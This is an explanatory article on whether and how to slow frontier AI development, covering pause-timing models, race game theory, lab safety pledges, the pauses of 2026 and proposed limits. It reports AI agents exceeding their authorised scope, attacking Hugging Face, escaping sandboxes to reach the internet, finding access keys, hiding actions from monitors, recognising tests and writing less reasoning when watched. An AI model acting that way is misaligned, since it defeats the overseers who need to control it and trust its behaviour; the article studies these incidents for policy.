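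Gan finds that an early pause is usually best, which seems to contradict Bostrom's advice. A 12-month pause at the start, with the lab's research compute moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If better models triple the productivity of safety research and half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best pause starts after about nine months. Waiting until then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so in this scenario whether to pause matters much more than exactly when.

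He also asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. The limits in his scenario are about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and a year's delay. No policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69%, one policy meets both. Under it, the lab spends a year on safety alone, then develops its models at the original speed with a smaller share of its much larger stock of compute. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months, which few companies would survive.

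The precision is misleading because the inputs, including the 75%, are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that strict safety reviews would lower the risk to 40%, and he treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. The model therefore assumes that waiting helps and cannot be evidence that it does. Since nobody has measured how productive safety research is, a rule that responds to evidence may be wiser than a fixed delay. Gan cites another 2026 model, by Koh and Sanguanmoo, in which an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case.

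### Whose lives count

Economists and philosophers could agree about every technical fact and still disagree about how fast to develop AI, because they consider different people's interests. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts future generations, and humanity's survival matters most. Ordinary deaths then hardly affect the calculation, and the relevant danger of waiting is that something else wipes out humanity first.

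The next table applies the one-line model to a risk that starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year. The 0.1% in the last row is only an illustration.

| Yearly danger of waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's death rate | None | 10% |
| 0.8%, the present death rate | 5 years | 3.3% |
| 0.1%, extinction from other causes | 14 years | 0.4% |

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational even for humanity as a whole. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk, so they might respond to safer methods by launching sooner, leaving the risk no lower.

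Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the further away they are, can favor either launching sooner or waiting longer. In Bostrom's model, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice without discounting is to launch immediately. With a 3% discount rate, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the distant centuries of life then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is again the best choice, because an impatient person wants that better life soon.

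In Jones's model, caring more about the future makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because many future people would live longer too. Most people would probably see the 91% as a reason to doubt the model. Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people feel otherwise.

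### Paying for safety

A government may not have to decide whether future people count. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that an appeal to future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which a democratic government cannot demand. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates this spending from the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per person. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of national output every year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the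 Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

Jones's full model justifies spending at least 1% of output a year on AI safety in most cases, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States that is around $300 billion, probably far more than the labs would spend if they gave a third of their research budgets to safety. Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

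The $100,000 is the value of removing the entire 1% risk. Nobody knows how much risk a given sum would remove, especially while good safety researchers are scarce.

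## What happens when one company slows down alone

Most of those models treat society as a single decision-maker choosing when to launch. But a frontier lab has competitors, which may win the customers, investors and researchers it loses by waiting. Its chief executive can therefore believe that every lab should slow down and still refuse to go first.

### Two companies, two games

The table gives invented payoffs for two companies that must each choose to slow down or race. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is Company A's.

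| Company A | Company B | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Slows | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Slows | Races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If two companies, A and B, are in a prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by slowing down. Each would gain by breaking a promise to slow down, so the promise needs to be backed by a penalty for racing.

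In the assurance game, overtaking a rival that has slowed is worth only 2, perhaps because A's managers think racing could cause a disaster that would hurt them too. A prefers to slow if B slows and to race if B races. If q is the chance that B slows, slowing is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should slow when q is above one half. Good evidence that B plans to slow could be enough to stop the race, but such assurance is harder to get with more companies. If A has four rivals and each is 80% likely to slow, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is only 41%.

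The labs talk as if they were in an assurance game. In its November statement, OpenAI complains of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same, because it risks nothing by offering to slow down if everyone else does when somebody is sure to refuse. A lab would give better evidence that it meant the offer by accepting inspections that could catch it cheating.

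Researchers disagree about whether competition in AI is closer to a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that supporters of racing assume a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that they may overestimate what the winner gains. If so, overtaking a rival that slows down is worth less, and the race may become an assurance game. The paper adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

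*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which a large advantage for the winner makes the players race however big the catastrophe. In standard theory, by contrast, a player should wait longer when a mistake would do more harm. A shared catastrophe would hurt a company that held back as much as one that raced, so a company that expects its rivals to race may see no point in holding back. This reasoning is weaker if each additional racer adds to the danger, because a company that holds back then makes itself a little safer too.

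### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s, using that team's s, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

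A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or total safety if this exceeds 1. To see why, suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so recklessness costs it less while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

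The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In a model of an AI race, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. If e is 1, a leader half a unit ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster. Reducing enmity makes the race much safer. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving e lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

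Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

The model is too simple to predict what any lab will do. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any lab had won. Its teams also choose only once, while real labs compete again with every new AI model and can reward or punish each other's behaviour.

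The result about information concerns what teams know about one another's capabilities, whereas a company in the assurance game needs to know whether its rivals are taking precautions. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text that the company calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. In the race model, a rival could use that figure to judge how close it is and be tempted to cut corners. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. An agreement on capability thresholds also requires some shared measure.

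### When a month costs more than a month

A one-month pause today would put a lab about a month behind its competitors. Rodriguez expects the same pause to put a lab further behind as AI takes over research. If OpenAI paused for a month after Anthropic had automated all of its research, thousands of copies of Anthropic's AI could do several months' worth of work in that time, and improve as they did it. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work.

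Suppose full automation let a lab make four months of progress, at today's pace, in one month. A rival that paused for that month would fall behind by the amount of progress that now takes four months. If the rival later automated its own research equally well, it would reach each new level of capability only about a month later than if it had not paused. The gap could grow, though, if the leader used its better model to win customers and spent the money on more chips. Nobody has seen this happen, and it depends on research continuing to speed up after automation.

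If company A merely feared that slowing down alone would be worth −2 instead of 0 in the assurance game above, it would need to be more than 75% sure that B would slow down before slowing down itself, up from 50%. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a good reason to agree to it before their research is fully automated.

### Clauses about competitors

If another developer releases a model that could help cause severe harm and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area", according to its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

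OpenAI's reason is that the rival's release could raise the risk for everyone and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". If a terrorist can get help from another company's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model does less good. The company says it must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It may then lower its safeguards only if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", if it announces the change, and if it keeps the safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

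Rodriguez's paraphrase of the clause, "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", leaves out these conditions. They are substantial, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and its leaders can act without its internal safety group. The least careful lab could also set the standard for the rest. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could lower its own to 3, as long as it judged the overall risk to be hardly any higher. The company's reason makes sense for misuse but not for loss of control, because one lab's careless release doesn't make another lab's model less likely to escape.

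The framework also says that OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model with a Critical level of capability until it has specified safeguards for that level. Because OpenAI sets those requirements itself, the halt can be very short. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the company's first model to reach that level, in cybersecurity, and described the safeguards. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

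Anthropic also made its promise to stop depend on its competitors. Its 2023 policy said it would pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge for when Anthropic has no significant lead. If it has one, it promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or no longer has that lead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe.

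This rule is close to what the leader does in the race model when everyone's capability is public, which is to take more care the further ahead it is. If every lab adopted the rule, the second-placed lab would never have to stop, and the leader would have to stop only until the second caught up. The new promise may still be more honest than the old one, which Anthropic might well have broken under pressure, but it gives the least protection in a close race.

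In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's pledge at the time was to slow down only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches calls "a pledge that never has to be kept". OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must set the rules.

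### The pauses and delays of 2026

Labs slowed down alone several times in 2026, which the simplest prisoner's dilemma would not predict. The table lists what they announced or reporters found out. In the column on outside checks, "none public" means that nobody outside the company is known to have confirmed the pause and its dates.

| Company and date | Stated trigger | What stopped | Length | Outside check | Known cost |
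|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Mythos too dangerous for the public | General release of Mythos | About four months | None public | "A significant chunk" of its lead |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | None public | "Great cost and delays" |
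| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | None public | Not stated |
| Meta, disclosed 15 September | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model | Not stated | None public | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model got onto the internet | Training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | One software flaw on public record | "A real competitive cost" |
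| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Planned October release | Not stated | None public | Not stated |
| Anthropic, November | None; the company calls it proactive | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None public | Not stated |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pause. After the Hugging Face attack, the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then strengthened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity being monitored. Monitoring continues to use compute after a pause ends, and a rival that skips it can use that compute for research.

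The August announcement may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit to a similar pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal it had temporarily paused some advanced training. One of the incidents behind the pause involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming training and internal use. OpenAI says it paused because a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also links the pause to agents that exceeded their tasks on US government websites and found developers' access keys on the Education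 Department's site.

During those eleven days, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a common data-compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the Brotli project has since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This is good public evidence that the work took place, though it doesn't verify the length of the pause. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every hole that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

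OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before it ended. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google rolled out between mid-October and 18 November. These releases were surely in preparation before OpenAI stopped, so the pause did not cause them, but they came out while OpenAI's next model was on hold.

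Most of the pauses in training followed a lab's own accidents and lasted days or weeks. They show that labs will sometimes slow down after a scare, which is better than you would expect from the game-theory models. They are much weaker evidence that a lab would stop for a year, or before anything had gone wrong. Fixing a test environment also protects the company's own network and reputation, so a lab might have paused even if it cared nothing for public safety.

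### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practice, and calls this the "Race to the Top". When recruits say they joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

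OpenAI's framework contains evidence for his view. In two footnotes, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy, and credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Altman also said in September 2026 that OpenAI would bring outside evaluators into its development teams, soon after Anthropic had committed to this. Yet OpenAI's framework also contains the clause about competitors, and weaker promises may spread along with good practices. Anthropic's revision came ten months after OpenAI's, although this doesn't prove that one led to the other.

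Mowshowitz objects that while Anthropic competes on safety, it also has to build more powerful AI to stay in front, which pushes its rivals to do the same. If its safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, spreading them does little to make up for speeding up the race. He also worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever practices they think it favors, giving other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. His first objection is stronger, because competition for recruits can spread evaluators and safety reports, which cost relatively little, but has yet to produce a rule that makes a leading lab give up its lead.

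Even before Amodei's September essay, cynics had other explanations for the pauses. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists their claims that the labs wanted to keep out challengers, wanted to limit spending before selling shares, or had run out of compute. He also allows that the labs may be frightened by what they see. The flaws OpenAI found make a compute shortage alone an unlikely explanation for September, but the labs could easily have had several motives at once.

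Anthropic's delay of its next model attracted the most suspicion. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company had told investors in October that it had delayed a new model "for more than a month". Since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It has also held back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which customers would notice more than a late training run.

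The secrecy is a bigger problem than doubts about Anthropic's sincerity. In the assurance game, a company slows down when it has good evidence that its rival is slowing down. Google can't see Anthropic's training schedule, so the delay gives Google little reason to slow down, even if Anthropic is telling the truth.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Lotz. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. Critics say the rise shows that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. But if investors don't punish a six-week delay, labs have less excuse to say that competition prevents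 one.

### What antitrust law allows

Companies could avoid the disadvantage of slowing alone by agreeing to slow together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers have warned the labs that coordination could count as such a deal.

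Safety may not be a good enough defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court answered that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition is harmful. An agreement between AI companies to postpone models because racing is dangerous would look similar.

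The labs have other legal options. Each may pause on its own, and they may jointly ask Congress for a rule that binds them all, even if it would profit them. They can also usually share safety research and agree on technical standards, as long as they don't use these to fix prices or shut out competitors. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, but he gave no details.

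Amodei wants the government to consider an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thinks the labs don't need one. Lehane is probably right about shared tests and incident reports. But an agreement on when to train or release the next model is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, and the labs would be unwise to try it without legal protection. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, suspects that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety would help them keep their lead. A broad exemption would give him more reason to worry, because companies that met to agree on a safety test could also agree on how long to make customers wait for a better model.

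## Proposed ways to slow development

In September Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development. First, each lab would give embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where antitrust law prevents this. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify that the other complies. Anthropic could begin the first step on its own, but the others need the cooperation of rival labs, Congress or China.

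In November he added five principles for a law on frontier AI, which Mynavi News summarises:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models, and officials can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier lab accepts embedded evaluators.
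4. A much more capable model has to wait before it helps to build its successors.
5. Officials can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

The waiting period and the capability standards would slow development by design. The other three would mostly supply the evidence needed to enforce them.

### Capability thresholds

The labs' own safety frameworks already set capability thresholds, and a lab may develop a model as fast as it likes until the model reaches one. Amodei wants the authorities to enforce such thresholds, and OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful labs don't fall behind careless ones. Models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so OpenAI thinks the test at the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor them.

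The delay this causes depends on how hard the safeguards are to build. The Critical threshold delayed Astra for only two days after OpenAI announced that the model had reached it. If the requirement were a reliable way to tell whether a superintelligent model is honest, the delay could last for decades. Supporters like that the delay varies, because a lab loses no time if it solves the safety problem quickly.

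The rule fails if tests miss the danger. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. If Astra recognised tests at random and behaved well in the ones it recognised, it would look about half as dangerous as it is, and testers could allow for that. This is harder to do if a model recognises the elaborate tests of dangerous behaviour and misses only the routine ones.

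Officials would also have to set the thresholds. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Lifland thinks officials will have to make contested judgment calls about which models to block while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still wants them to have that power, which he thinks is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

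Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would ideally regulate risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company's work adds, and the law might require less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month. This would give labs a reason to choose a training method that is safer but ten times less efficient, which a rule about capability alone would not. But a 1% monthly risk adds up to more than 11% over a year, so that limit would be tolerable only for a short time. The group also admits that such subjective estimates are vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

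### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI would like to attach thresholds to something easier to measure than danger. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes perplexity, the measure of text prediction that the company has begun to publish. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of N tokens,

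perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the right tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The negative logarithms average 1.04, so the perplexity is 2.83. The model was about as uncertain as someone choosing each time among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1.

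OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* identifies this as the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of error in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics with a later model at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

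He wants labs to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody crosses until people have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Engineers can track perplexity during pretraining, so a lab could stop before it had a dangerous model to contain. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute misses. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

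Pachocki himself lists four problems with perplexity as a measure of progress. Labs use different data, and OpenAI measured its models on internal code that rivals can't see. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows how low it can go, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and near that floor a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in ability. Finally, it doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, notably reasoning, which makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

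The reasoning problem is the most serious one for a perplexity limit. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. A perplexity limit would have to be one of several limits, at least one of which covers reasoning.

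The difficulty of comparing labs is easier to fix. A model's perplexity score currently depends on how its lab splits text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 99, splitting the passage into 100 tokens gives a log-perplexity of 0.99, while splitting it into 80 longer tokens gives 1.24 for equally good predictions. An independent body could instead test every model on the same secret text and divide its total loss by the number of characters. This would address much of the complaint by Microsoft's AI chief that labs' scores are not directly comparable, reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Researchers at Google DeepMind also object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, which this change would not address.

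Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date, so nobody can say how much time his plan would gain. He thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If he is right, a limit that takes the labs two years to negotiate could come after models have passed it.

### Waiting periods

Anthropic's 14-day wait keeps a newly trained frontier model out of capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing it to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction in check.

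Suppose a lab's research cycle takes 120 days, and the wait adds its full length to each cycle. The table shows how much the number of cycles per year falls, and what happens if AI later shortens the cycle to 30 days.

| Waiting period | Cut in the rate, 120-day cycle | Cut in the rate, 30-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 32% |
| 60 days | 33% | 67% |
| 90 days | 43% | 75% |

The comparison with a control rod fits because the wait slows development more as the cycle gets faster. Under a full 90-day wait, a lab could complete at most about four cycles a year, even if the research itself took no time.

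The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. This is partly why Lifland's group expects the legal version to delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. The group has proposed a stricter version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow research and postpone the point at which a model could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its aims.

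The length also affects what people can learn. Fourteen days is enough to catch obvious faults. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so 60 to 90 days is about long enough for one serious outside study.

A lab could avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also use a partly trained version while the final one was still in training, unless the law covered both. Safety work is exempt from Anthropic's trial, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. The newsletter's author runs coding agents under written rules, and one agent twice ignored a rule in capital letters. He trusts restrictions built into the software more than written rules. Anthropic could similarly block capabilities teams' access to the new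 model for two weeks and show the access logs to its embedded evaluators.

### Limits on compute

Officials can apply a cap on training runs before a model exists, because they can estimate a run's size from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips do about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in four months, so a cap of 10²⁶ operations would forbid that run.

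The main weakness of a fixed compute cap is that it gets looser as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every three months, after a year a lab could stay within the cap and build a model that would have needed 16 times as much compute at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. A lab could also use more compute for reinforcement learning or thousands of small experiments, so regulators have to define what counts as part of a run. Amodei himself concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express.

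Dean and Larsen propose limiting a company's total capabilities research to 15% of its compute. The company would use the rest to serve customers, do safety research and screen for misuse. It would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable. An independent auditor would verify the totals before the company published them.

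They roughly estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to set up a more durable regime. They say they are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

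The figures for the invented company only illustrate how a lab might divide its compute. In one version of its accounts, capabilities get 64% and customers 19%. In another, capabilities get about 20% and customers 51%. The nearest published measurement is Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety, which excludes the compute that serves customers. Nobody outside the labs therefore knows how severe a 15% cap would be.

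If the invented 64% were right, the cap would remove more than three quarters of a company's capabilities compute. But the 15% allowed under the cap would grow with the company's total compute. If that total tripled every year, capabilities compute would return to its old level after about 16 months, or about 11 months if the starting share were 40%. By this rough estimate, the proposal would delay progress instead of stopping it, and a company under the cap would have a reason to buy more chips.

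The AI Futures Project has suggested tighter limits, under which companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving only 5% for everything else. At the extreme, a law could pause frontier development by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The government would measure capabilities separately and adjust the shares if models were still improving too fast.

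Auditors can only check the chips they know about. A company could hide a cluster, mislabel its jobs or pay an uncovered firm to do its research. Data from customer conversations can also improve the next model, so Dean and Larsen separately count the customer compute that feeds back into training. Once a cap ended, a company could switch its chips from serving customers to training almost at once, which would produce the jump that people fear from compute overhang.

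### Chips that can't practically train models

The pause that Fithian and his colleagues proposed in October 2026 would deal with that jump by changing the chips. Training a model requires some operations that running it does not, and an inference-only chip restricts those operations. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that such chips could also block any model that had not passed safety standards. The restriction would apply equally to human researchers and to an AI trying to train its successor.

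Some designs would build an approved model's weights permanently into the chip. Companies already make chips for single models, but few customers want one while the best models go out of date so quickly. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that a long pause would make these chips a better investment. Businesses could keep getting cheaper and faster AI, though not more capable frontier models.

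Once the United States and China agreed to the plan, governments would stop production of training-capable chips, register and monitor existing ones, and phase them out as inference-only chips replaced them. Fithian thinks a few governments could control new production, because ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, depends on one German company for its mirrors. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Tax records would make existing chips easier to find, since businesses report expensive equipment to claim deductions. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves" with some training-capable chips.

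They believe the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. That condition would be hard to meet. If efficiency rose by 50% a year, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need only about 1,700 after ten years. If it tripled each year, the run would need two. These gains would probably slow a lot if researchers had few chips for experiments, but inspectors could still safely overlook fewer old chips each year.

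Control of the supply chain may not last long enough either. In the pessimistic case described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training spread over many sites and new chip factories in restricted countries weaken that control by about 2032. In the optimistic case, this happens by about 2036. A ten-year pause that began in 2027 would run past both dates. Control would last longer if an agreement persuaded those countries to stop building their own factories, but the pause would then depend much more on the agreement than on control of the chip supply.

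Methods for proving what a large cluster has been training do not yet work at frontier scale without slowing the cluster too much. Inference-only chips would not stop every gain in ability, because a lab could let existing models reason for longer or have many copies work together without training new weights. The plan would do much more to prevent a more capable Astra than to prevent more ambitious uses of the present one.

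### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could check the logs needed to enforce waiting periods and compute caps, although they would not slow development themselves. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Examining training would help with models that behave well only in tests, because evaluators could see which behaviour the training had rewarded.

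Banking also shows that access alone does not ensure problems get fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that Fed supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors had legal powers, whereas METR has access to Anthropic by invitation. A law would have to protect evaluators' access and require a regulator to respond to what they report.

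The main difficulty in placing evaluators inside AI companies would be finding people who understand frontier training and have the trust of both the labs and the labs' critics. Putting six evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take only 36 people. *ModelTalk* describes METR as having a "monopoly on trust", and one idea in the discussion is jury duty for AI researchers. Rotating evaluators this way would also make it harder for them to become too friendly with the staff they watch.

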